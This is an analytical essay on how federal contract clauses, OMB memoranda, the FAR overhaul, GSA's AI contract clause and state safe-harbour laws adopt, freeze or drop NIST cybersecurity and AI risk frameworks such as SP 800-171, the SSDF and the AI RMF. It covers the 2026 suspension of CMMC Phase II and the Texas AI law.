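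In spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3. The clause's standard wording would have required it in solicitations issued after publication, with no transition period. The proposed CMMC rule, however, specifically cited Revision 2. According to *Crisis Averted*, a blog post by Summit 7, which sells compliance services, contractors would probably have had to implement Revision 3 to satisfy the clause and maintain Revision 2 to obtain certification.

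The department avoided this with a class deviation, an instruction to its buyers to depart from a standard clause across a whole class of contracts. It issued the deviation on 2 May 2024, effective immediately, and NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May. The substitute clause names Revision 2 and applies until the department rescinds the deviation. In *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's "Just-in-Time" Class Deviation* (2024), which explained the change to its suppliers, Lockheed Martin accepted that the requirements should evolve with the threats but called the move to Revision 3 "a significant undertaking for the industry".

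More than two years later, defence contractors were still working to a version that NIST had superseded. *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the deviation in its subtitle as a way for the department to "retake control" of its cybersecurity requirements. That seems right, because when contracts cite the standard without fixing a version, NIST in effect decides what they require. The department had accepted this until the burden became too great.

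Naming a fixed version, as the deviation does, could also protect contracts from political pressure on NIST. If a White House made NIST weaken a standard, contracts that named the older version would keep the stronger text. But they would also miss improvements, as they have with Revision 3, and the department could still weaken the requirements itself. It changed its clause for all new contracts with a single memo, and it could use another to name a weaker version.

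### Why a signed contract outlasts a change of policy

Federal purchasing rules specify which standard clauses government buyers put into contracts. Once both sides have signed, the company's duty comes from the contract, and a new policy does not change its wording. Changing the wording requires a modification, a formal amendment to that contract. Changes to the purchasing rules therefore normally apply to solicitations issued after the changes take effect.

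A simple model gives an idea of how long an abandoned requirement could last. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that every contract lasts T years, that start dates are spread evenly over time, and that the government drops a requirement from new awards but leaves existing contracts alone. On the day of the change, the time left on the existing contracts is spread evenly between zero and T years. After t years, the contracts that had less than t years left have expired, and they make up a fraction t/T of the total. The share still bound is therefore

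1 − t/T, for t between 0 and T.

If contracts last five years, 80% of them still contain the requirement after one year, 60% after two, and 20% after four, which is a full presidential term. If a president removed a requirement on the first day in office, some companies would still have to meet it when the next president took office.

Real contracts differ from the model in several ways, the most important being that the government can modify them early. Many federal contracts also have a base period, often a year, followed by options that let the government extend the work, and each option is a convenient time to change the terms. If buyers removed the requirement at the next yearly option, a nominally five-year contract would behave as if T were one, and the requirement would be gone within a year. If they exercised the options without changing the terms, the requirement would last the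 full five years.

Contract lengths also vary, so using the average can mislead. Suppose half of the contracts in force last one year and the other half last ten. The average is 5.5 years, so the formula gives 64% of contracts still bound after two years. The true share is 40%, because all the short contracts have expired and four-fifths of the long ones remain. The model also weights all contracts equally, regardless of their value or the sensitivity of their data, though one long weapons programme may matter more than hundreds of small purchases.

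The parties' interests matter more than these details. A company will seldom object to removing a costly duty, so the two sides can quickly agree to that change. If the government wants to add a duty, the company can ask for more money. A signed contract therefore protects a company from new requirements better than it protects a standard from a department that no longer wants it. The standard is safer when the government neglects the subject, because removing it would mean modifying every contract.

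### Liability for false scores

The False Claims Act gives contractors another reason to take SP 800-171 seriously. A person who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs the annual affirmation without checking it risks liability. Private individuals, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers.

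The Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against false cybersecurity claims in 2021, through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, and continued after Trump returned to office. Fuentes and colleagues cite two settlements, of $4.6 million and $875,000. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to the larger one in March 2025. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not update its entry until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena.

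The Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in September 2025. The Justice Department said that a Georgia Tech cyber-defence research laboratory had failed to run antivirus software on its computers, and that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million. It had reported scores showing that some requirements were unmet, but the government alleged that it had misstated when it would meet them and had not followed its plans for doing so.

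These sums are small compared with the $6.8 billion that the government obtained under the act in fiscal year 2025 across all types of cases. But they are large enough to give a research laboratory or a mid-sized contractor good reason to check its score before submitting it.

Liability under the False Claims Act can also outlast the requirement itself. The government generally has six years to sue over a false claim, and in some circumstances up to ten. A contractor that was paid in 2025 based on a false score could still face a lawsuit in 2031, even if the Pentagon had dropped the requirement by then. But the act depends on binding text, so once a clause is removed from a contract, later conduct cannot breach it. The Justice Department also still chooses which cases to pursue itself.

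### The suspension of July 2026

From 10 November 2026, Phase II of CMMC would have required most contractors with defence-related CUI to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July. The department's memo to buyers, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, forbids them to require Level 2 certification by an outside assessor or any Level 3 assessment during the suspension. The department still enforces Revision 2 through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led checks. Scores, annual affirmations and the 72-hour reporting rule also remain.

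Fuentes and colleagues advised that the department could still demand an outside assessment at its discretion, but the memo's wording rules that out.

The memo also requires buyers to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable. They must remove the suspended requirements from signed contracts before exercising the next option, or at the next scheduled administrative modification. Until a contract is modified, the company remains bound by the old terms. By ordering changes to contracts already in force, the department went further than the run-off model assumes. Few contracts can have contained the suspended terms, since CMMC had been in contracts for only eight months and Phase II had not begun.

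The department left the two CMMC rules in place and told buyers not to use the most important part. Repealing the rules would have taken a new rulemaking. A regulation that depends on officials choosing to apply it is easier to suspend than one that binds companies directly.

#### The cost objections

*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, identifies the effect on small businesses as the main reason for the pause. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs". The federal Small Business Administration put the cost at up to about $593,800 per certification, according to a summary by the trade association ACRA.

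Other estimates are lower, and they suggest that most of the expense comes from meeting the security requirements. Fuentes and colleagues estimate that an outside assessment costs about $105,000, and that the first year of work to meet SP 800-171 costs $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger company. On these numbers, the suspension saves a small business about two-fifths of the combined cost and a larger company about a sixth. Companies still bear the rest because the department kept the 110 requirements.

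Contractors can build compliance costs into the rates they charge the government, as a Pentagon official told Federal News Network in 2025. This helps a small company less when it is bidding for its first defence contract, because it would have to pay for certification before knowing whether it would win.

Assessors were also in short supply. More than 100,000 companies needed an assessment, and only about 100 organisations were accredited to perform one. Because certificates lasted three years, each organisation would have had to average more than six assessments a week. GAO had warned about this in March 2026, when it found that the department had not documented how it would cope with too few assessors. Officials replied that they could issue waivers, but GAO thought that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. Four months later, the department stopped the phase.

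#### The case for outside assessment

The 2019 inspector general's report gives good reason to doubt that self-assessment is enough, and newer evidence supports that doubt. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' scores reached a record high in 2026 even as contractors doubted their accuracy. Fuentes and colleagues mention industry reports that outside assessments had also been uncovering breaches of export-control law that companies did not know about. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that nothing could replace third-party checks. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but its position fits the MORSECORP case, in which the company's own score was 246 points higher than the consultant's.

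In September, Davies criticised CMMC on different grounds. She argued that an assessment records a company's security at one moment while threats change continuously, and that the programme ignored factory-floor machinery. Both points are reasonable, but the first applies equally to the remaining self-assessments, which companies with CUI carry out only every three years.

### The task force and the government-wide rule

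Alongside the suspension, the department set up a task force to review CMMC in 60 days and asked companies for their views. Its questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reproduced, covered SP 800-171 as well as certification. The department asked which security controls cost the most for the least measurable benefit, so the review could eventually extend to the 110 requirements themselves.

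The department received more than 1,100 responses, with over 10,000 pages of documents, and more than 3,000 people attended its meetings around the country. Davies said over half of the respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Respondents chose to write in, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think. Many complained that the department marked CUI inconsistently, which left them unsure what they had to protect. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

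The review period ended on 11 September. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department set no date for restarting Phase II when it announced the suspension, and it is not known to have set one since. The law firm Skadden noted in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) that, in July, officials had not ruled out cancelling certification entirely. Even if they cancelled it, Congress's 2020 requirement for a supplier cybersecurity framework would still apply, though the department has considerable freedom in designing that framework.

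While the Pentagon was cutting back its checks, the rest of the government was moving towards adopting its requirements. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rulebook, proposed a CUI clause for all agencies. It issued a revised proposal in June 2026 as part of the new administration's overhaul of the FAR. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) reports that the new version would require Revision 3 of SP 800-171 instead of Revision 2 and give companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of eight. The council also removed language about contractors' liability for incidents. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products would remain exempt.

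Unlike the compute reporting rule and other unfinished products of Executive Order 14110, this proposal continued to advance after the change of president. It had the advantage of carrying out an older order that was still in force, and defence contractors had already spent years working to the same NIST document. The council also made the proposal easier for companies to accept by relaxing the reporting deadline and removing the liability language.

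If the rule becomes final in this form, companies that work for both civilian agencies and the Pentagon could have to meet Revision 3 under one contract and Revision 2 under another, a problem the 2024 class deviation was meant to prevent. The Pentagon announced in July that it intends to move CMMC to Revision 3 but gave no timetable. The proposal would also let civilian agencies require outside verification, so a company could need an independent assessment to handle a civilian agency's documents while the Pentagon accepted the company's self-assessment for weapons drawings.

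No final version of the government-wide rule is known as of early December 2026. Until there is one, the proposal binds nobody, and the council can still drop the clause or change the revision named in the proposal.

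## Federal buying rules for secure software and for AI

The CUI clause has at least reached a formal proposal. An earlier plan to write NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) into the FAR never produced a finished rule. The SSDF sets out practices for building software with fewer security flaws. In January 2026 the White House dropped the requirement behind the plan. That requirement existed only in a memorandum, so the government could withdraw it quickly.

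### From the SSDF to a signed form

NIST published the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) in 2020. President Biden gave it a role in federal purchasing through Executive Order 14028, signed on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software updates. He told NIST to identify practices that make the software supply chain more secure, and told the Office of Management and Budget to make agencies comply with them. In response, NIST revised the SSDF and reissued it in February 2022 as SP 800-218. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities after release.

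*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), issued as OMB memorandum M-22-18, made these practices a condition of selling software to the government. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a supplier before using its software. The requirement covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and firmware developed, or released in a major new version, after 14 September 2022. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could list the gaps, describe what it did instead and submit a plan for closing them. The agency could then decide to accept the software. Suppliers could also offer an outside assessment in place of a self-attestation.

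Young made the reference to NIST's guidance an open one, by requiring agencies to comply with it "and any subsequent updates".

The timetable slipped. Under M-22-18, agencies had until June 2023 to collect statements for critical software and until September 2023 for the rest. But OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not release the common form for these statements until March 2024, eighteen months after the memorandum. In the meantime, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-23-16, to clarify which companies had to sign. Agencies had used the common form for less than two years when the mandate ended.

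### How OMB withdrew the requirement

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda by issuing a third, M-26-05. Vought complained that they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. OMB also argued that the rescinded policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to address the threat from insecure hardware.

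Each agency must now choose its own way of checking software and hardware, based on a risk assessment. It may still use the common form and the SSDF, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) on request. It must still keep a complete inventory of its software.

"Unproven" is fair, because the defence contractors' scores showed that a signed statement is weak evidence of what a company does. But nobody has proved that two dozen agencies will do better with their own methods. The point about hardware justifies adding a hardware requirement, but it doesn't explain why OMB had to drop the software one.

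OMB could act easily because the requirement existed only in its own memoranda. Young had noted in 2022 that the FAR Council planned to propose a rule on a standard attestation form, but the council never finished one. Four days before Biden left office, his Executive Order 14144 told the council to write software attestations into the regulation, but Trump removed that passage in June 2025. By January 2026 OMB had no rule to repeal and no public comments to answer. M-22-18 also bound agencies, not suppliers, so most suppliers' duty lasted only as long as agencies kept asking for the form.

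Unlike Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14028 remained in force, including its instruction to OMB, after the memorandum that gave it practical effect had ended. In M-22-18, OMB had also relied on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which lets OMB's director set security standards for agencies but does not require this particular one. A supplier or security group would have had little chance of enforcing Biden's instruction in court, because presidents routinely add a disclaimer that an order creates no enforceable rights.

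### What remained of the SSDF

In Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump had meanwhile told NIST to set up a consortium with industry by 1 August and develop guidance that demonstrates secure development practices based on the SSDF. He also told it to publish a preliminary update of the SSDF by 1 December 2025 and a final one within 120 days of that. If NIST kept to the schedule, it had published the preliminary update but not the final one when OMB dropped the mandate. The administration wanted to improve the standard without making every supplier vouch for following it.

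SAFECode, an industry group whose members include large software companies, criticised the decision. It had not found the attestation especially burdensome, and had objected mainly that the form covered only some of the SSDF's practices. The group thought any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway and would produce the evidence in its ordinary work. It worried that each agency might invent its own requirements, so that suppliers would spend time preparing different paperwork for different customers. It urged agencies to keep using the SSDF, and pointed to a Defense Department software guidebook that had already adopted it.

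This is reasonable evidence that large suppliers will keep following the SSDF. They have built it into how they work, and a single federal form suits a company that sells to many agencies. The evidence is much weaker for smaller or less careful companies. If mature developers met the framework without a mandate, the mandate mattered mainly for the others, which are the most likely to stop following it.

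### Removing clauses from the regulation

A finished FAR rule would have given the SSDF more protection, though perhaps not much more, because an agency can stop using a clause by issuing a class deviation. The Pentagon used one in 2024 to keep contractors on Revision 2 of SP 800-171.

In 2025 the government stopped using a decades-old contract clause without first amending the regulation that required it. Executive Order 11246, signed by President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required affirmative action. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) carried those duties into contracts through a standard equal-opportunity clause. President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025 and let contractors continue under the old rules for 90 days. The clause was still in the FAR, but in mid-February the council for civilian agencies' purchasing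 rules authorised class deviations, and agencies began leaving it out of new solicitations. Separate clauses on hiring veterans and people with disabilities stayed in use because Congress had required them by statute.

Sixty years of use therefore gave the equal-opportunity clause little protection once its order was revoked. An SSDF clause might have been somewhat more likely to survive, since it was far less controversial, but officials could have removed it in the same way.

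Trump then applied the method to the whole FAR. In Executive Order 14275 of April 2025, he ordered a rewrite that would keep only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement", in the words of Redstone GCI, a consultancy for government contractors. He also asked officials to consider making any surviving provision not required by statute expire after four years unless the council renewed it.

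Agencies began using the new text well before the council put it through formal rulemaking. The council posted model wording for the FAR one part at a time, and agencies were to adopt each part by class deviation within 30 days, according to a procurement memorandum from the Department of Commerce (2025). Commerce had issued 14 such memoranda before replacing them with one covering parts 1 to 53. Redstone GCI reports that the rewrite was completed in October 2025. The Pentagon issued its own deviations in December.

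The rewrite kept some requirements that Congress had not dictated. The clause on basic safeguarding of contractors' computer systems, whose 15 requirements are also the first level of CMMC, remains under a new number, as JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* notes. Officials must have considered those requirements worth keeping on other grounds. The rewrite dropped a different clause, on privacy and security safeguards in information technology contracts. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's tracker of the changes describes that clause's subject as better addressed by the basic safeguarding clause and the CUI rule, but the CUI rule is still a proposal, so for now only the safeguarding clause exists as a replacement. The same tracker records that the rules for emergency purchases barely changed, since statutes mandate nearly all of them.

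Officials can also use deviations to add duties. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government can buy from. Its deviations may include new language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires, according to a memo that GSA (2026) updated in July. GSA used a deviation to introduce FAR 52.222-90, a clause that requires contractors to provide reports and open their records to the government. It let its buyers decide whether to amend contracts that expire by the end of 2026, which implies that it expected them to amend contracts that expire later.

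### GSA's clause on AI

GSA chose this route for AI too, releasing draft clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026 for contracts involving any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would give the government ownership of everything its staff put into an AI system and everything the system produced for them, and would bar suppliers from training models on that material. Contractors could use only American AI. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident and seven days to report any change that weakened a system's safety guardrails or made its answers less truthful.

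The draft also required systems to be truthful and politically neutral, following an order Trump issued in July 2025. It barred systems from refusing government requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although it did not require the supplier to retrain the model to comply. A developer's usual restrictions on what its model helps with could have conflicted with its contract.

GSA mentioned the AI RMF only once, in a list of documents that the contractor must hand over on request. The list includes system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". GSA gave no version number and would accept existing commercial documents, such as a system card (a summary of a model's abilities and limits that developers often publish). A supplier could probably have met this requirement without changing how it managed risk. The AI RMF has no pass mark, so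 a contracting officer would also have found it difficult to show that a document was inconsistent with it.

The March draft cites neither NIST testing guidance nor the Generative AI Profile. It lets GSA test systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" using the government's own benchmarks, without having to show contractors the tests. It also requires suppliers to describe their own testing methods on request, but only those for checking compliance with the neutrality principles.

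Industry objected that the draft was too broad. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April. On 17 June, GSA published a narrower version that applied only to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and only if they processed government data. It exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise the use of American systems.

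GSA used the AI RMF for a different purpose in the June version. It divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: the developer of a model, the company that hosts it, the company that adapts it for a particular use, and the company that delivers the finished product. GSA took these roles from the categories in Appendix A of AI RMF 1.0, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes the four definitions as aligned with version 1.0. Neither law firm's summary mentions NIST testing guidance, and Letson and colleagues confirm that the government kept its right to use undisclosed benchmarks.

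The reference was to a specific dated version of the AI RMF, so a later revision would not have changed the roles. It also used the framework only for its vocabulary. A company would have consulted Appendix A to find out which clause applied to it, and could then have ignored the framework's four functions.

#### The version now in force

GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. More than 75 comments followed, and the critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main complaints. GSA revised the clause again and issued it as a class deviation at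 the end of September, effective 19 October 2026.

| | March draft | June draft | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any AI capability | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Role of the AI RMF | Documentation consistent with it, on request | Source of four supply-chain roles | The four role definitions are gone |
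| Government testing | Own benchmarks, which it need not disclose | Same | Automated assessments on factors the government chooses |
| Companies further down the chain | Main contractor answers for them | A separate clause for each role | Clause flows down to those that perform AI tasks and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Use of American-controlled systems to be maximised | Foreign-control terms need not flow down for fully open models and open-source components |
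| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs for breach of the neutrality principles | Capped, percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Some of the AI RMF's wording seems to have outlasted the role definitions. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause now flows down to subcontractors that carry out AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring. Those are the first four headings in the AI RMF's Appendix A. Whether or not GSA still credits NIST for them, they determine who receives the clause and do not explain how to manage risk. The alert also reports that GSA cited a different NIST document, the control catalogue SP 800-53, to define open-source software.

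GSA relaxed several duties. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately, and that most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" were removed. But the government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, which appears in all three versions, is probably the clause's most useful provision for AI safety, and it does not draw on any NIST document.

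The clause is fairly easy to remove. It remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but given no dates. Long contracts may not preserve the clause either. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that can run for 20 years with options. But GSA regularly updates the terms of the whole catalogue at once, so a future administration could remove the clause the same way this one added it. GSA's buyers can decide whether to add it to other contracts already in force.

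The clause also covers only purchases made through GSA's contracts, and the FAR has no general equivalent. No FAR rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids either, as Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in late October.

### CSET's plan to enforce AI risk management through contracts

In May 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a plan for using federal purchasing to make AI suppliers manage risk. Its model was cybersecurity, where the government had written NIST's security standards into contracts and companies had often extended the resulting practices to their commercial business. Schoemaker expected that the same could happen with AI.

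Schoemaker correctly predicted that a government would use contracts to control AI suppliers, and this happened under a president who had revoked the order that prompted the paper. But GSA used its clause mainly to protect government data, limit foreign control and discourage political bias. Risk management of the kind in the AI RMF had been a vague line about documentation, and it was reduced to a way of sorting companies.

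Schoemaker anticipated part of the reason, warning that the AI RMF was voluntary and had no mandatory requirements or risk levels. Before the government could impose it on suppliers, Schoemaker wrote, NIST would have to revise it or write a new standard with requirements and an assessment. NIST is not known to have produced a list of requirements for AI comparable to SP 800-171, so even a GSA official who wanted to enforce the AI RMF would have had little to put in a contract.

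Schoemaker thought OMB's two risk categories in 2024, for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights, were too few because they treated a sorting arm on an assembly line like the seeker on a missile. Policy has gone in the opposite direction. OMB replaced the two categories with a single high-impact category in 2025. GSA's clause depends on whether a model handles government data, so a chatbot that summarises routine documents can face the same terms as one that helps decide benefit claims.

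Schoemaker also wanted outside auditors to check the riskier systems, with a government centre overseeing them and officials making the final decision. GSA's clause provides for government testing but does not set up a body of outside auditors, and the Pentagon has suspended most of its own outside assessments under CMMC. The shortage of CMMC assessors suggests that a similar system for AI would have struggled even with political support, since it would have had fewer qualified people to draw on and no settled standard for them to apply.

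The recommendation on incident reporting has fared better. Under the March draft, contractors would report incidents on a CISA form, so that the information would reach a central agency. The version in force gives them 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. But the March draft took its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which would cover a data breach but might not cover a model that gave dangerously wrong medical advice. Schoemaker's recommendation to train procurement staff depended least on the White House, because Congress had already ordered an AI training programme for them in 2022.

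The paper's figures give another reason for caution about the comparison with cybersecurity. The government awarded more than $760 billion in contracts a year, but only $3.3 billion, or about 0.4%, went to AI in 2022. Spending on AI has surely grown since, but leading AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers and can do without a federal contract more easily than a defence manufacturer can. GSA's revisions are consistent with this. Nvidia argued in its comments that obligations should follow the data rather than the authorship of a model, and GSA then limited the flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data.

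Schoemaker mentioned a more durable option, proposed legislation that would require agencies and their suppliers to use the AI RMF. Such a law would have given a contract clause a place in the rewritten FAR and the protection that the equal-opportunity clause lacked. Congress is not known to have passed one.

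## State laws and regulations that name a federal framework

Congress has not required agencies or their suppliers to use the AI RMF, but several state legislatures have named NIST documents in their statutes, which a president cannot repeal. Most of these laws reward companies for following a framework but do not require it. The reward is usually a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that can show they followed a named standard.

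A legislature that names an existing framework gets a long technical text without hiring experts to write one, and companies that operate in many states can prepare for one framework instead of fifty sets of rules. Business groups also object less to an optional benefit than to a new duty. But the state leaves part of its law to a federal agency, which may later change the text.

### Ohio's defence against data breach claims

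Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect on 2 November 2018, and other states have since copied its approach. The Act gives companies an affirmative defence, meaning facts that defeat a claim if the defendant proves them, even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. LexisNexis describes Ohio as the first state to encourage good cybersecurity this way instead of punishing companies that fall short of a particular framework.

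Suppose hackers steal customer records from a retailer and the customers sue for negligence. The customers must prove that the retailer failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure led to the breach and harmed them. To use the defence in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the retailer must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme. The programme must "reasonably conform" to a framework on the state's list, and its scale must suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. If the retailer proves all this, the claim fails, even if a jury would have found the retailer careless.

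The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and the control catalogue SP 800-53, along with standards from other bodies. Hospitals, banks and other regulated companies can rely on certain federal security rules instead.

The law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) cautioned that Ohio's law does not make a company immune from liability. The defence covers only tort claims, so a business customer can still sue for breach of contract and a regulator can still investigate. It also applies only to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so a customer in another state may be able to sue there under that state's law.

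Proving conformity could also be difficult. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes but has no pass mark, so each side would probably hire an expert to argue about whether the company had achieved them, and that dispute could take up most of a lawsuit. Conformity with SP 800-171 would be easier to argue because its requirements are specific, but a small retailer would find them much harder to meet. Court decisions applying the defence seem to be rare, and its main use may be in settlement talks.

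#### The one-year grace period

When the publisher of a listed framework revises it, Ohio companies have one year from the publication date printed in the revision to conform to the new version. The bill as introduced counted the year from the framework's "stated effective date", according to a comparison by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. NIST frameworks generally have no effective date, so the change made the deadline easier to work out.

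NIST published version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework on 26 February 2024, so companies relying on the framework had until 26 February 2025 to conform to the new version. The deadline for Revision 3 of SP 800-171 was 14 May 2025, but the Pentagon still holds its contractors to Revision 2. A defence contractor in Ohio that relies on SP 800-171 may therefore need to follow Revision 2 for its contracts and Revision 3 for its legal defence in state court. It can avoid this by choosing a different framework from the state's list for its legal defence.

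### Later cybersecurity laws

Other states kept Ohio's basic idea but changed what a company gets for complying. In 2021 Utah extended the defence to claims that a company had responded badly to a breach or failed to notify the people affected. It denied the defence to companies that knew of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's law of the same year protects a company with a conforming programme only from punitive damages, and not if the company was grossly negligent or worse. It also allows only six months to catch up with a revised framework. Iowa followed Ohio more closely in 2023.

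Texas adopted a version for small businesses in 2025, separate from its AI law. It protects companies with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary (punitive) damages, with requirements that increase with company size. To qualify, a company with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while one with 100 or more must conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This sensibly addresses a weakness in the Ohio model, under which a corner shop and a national retailer choose from the same list.

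Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida vetoed a stronger bill in June 2024. He objected that it would protect companies that only substantially complied with a standard, encouraging them to do the minimum, and that it could leave consumers without an adequate remedy after a breach. His objection applies to some extent to all of these laws. The safe harbour disadvantages the customers whose data were stolen, who had no say in whether the company used a framework or how well it did so. The laws are easier to justify if they persuade companies to improve their security before a breach, but there is little public evidence on whether they do.

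### Credit in health privacy enforcement

Congress used a weaker version of the same idea in a law that Trump signed on 5 January 2021. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the security rules for patient data under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). When it sets a fine, audits an organisation or negotiates a settlement under those rules, the law requires it to consider whether the organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months.

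The organisation must show this, and the department has said that written policies are not enough without evidence of use. An organisation that succeeds may get a smaller fine or a shorter audit. Unlike an Ohio defendant, it has no right to a particular result, because the department only has to consider the practices. The department may not increase a fine because an organisation lacks them.

Congress defined the practices partly by citing the 2014 provision that gave NIST the continuing task of supporting voluntary cybersecurity standards. The citation covers the Cybersecurity Framework whatever its title or version number. Ohio's list names the "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", a title that NIST dropped with version 2.0. A court would almost certainly accept version 2.0 as the current version of the same document, but the federal wording avoids the question.

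### Texas and the Generative AI Profile

The clearest AI example is Texas's HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, offers protection to a defendant that substantially complies with "the most recent version" of NIST's "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile", which NIST wrote under the revoked order. The bill refers to the profile, not the AI RMF itself, and the reference covers any later version of the profile. The same wording appears in the codified law, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026.

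It would be easy to take this for a general defence for companies that follow NIST's guidance, but it is much narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes there has been a violation;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines from a state agency;
- an internal review process, if the defendant also substantially complies with the profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

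Only the last of these depends on the profile. A company that finds a problem through red-teaming gets the same protection even if it has not read NIST's guidance. Following the profile carefully does not protect a company that never discovers the violation. The feedback route seems especially generous, because "other person" could include an ordinary customer with a complaint.

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. The company can avoid the lawsuit by fixing the violation in that time and confirming in writing that it has done so and changed its policies as needed. The defence therefore matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for those it can. The law does not specify who must prove that the defendant followed the profile, but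 defendants normally have to prove their own defences.

Most of the prohibitions apply only to deliberate conduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or unlawful discrimination. A company with a sound risk programme will rarely do these things and then discover them in an internal review. The defence is more plausible for duties that a company can breach by accident, such as a private company's duty to get proper consent before capturing fingerprints or voiceprints, or a healthcare provider's duty to tell patients it is using AI.

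Following the profile could also help a company before any lawsuit. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. A company that had followed the profile would already have most of this information on file.
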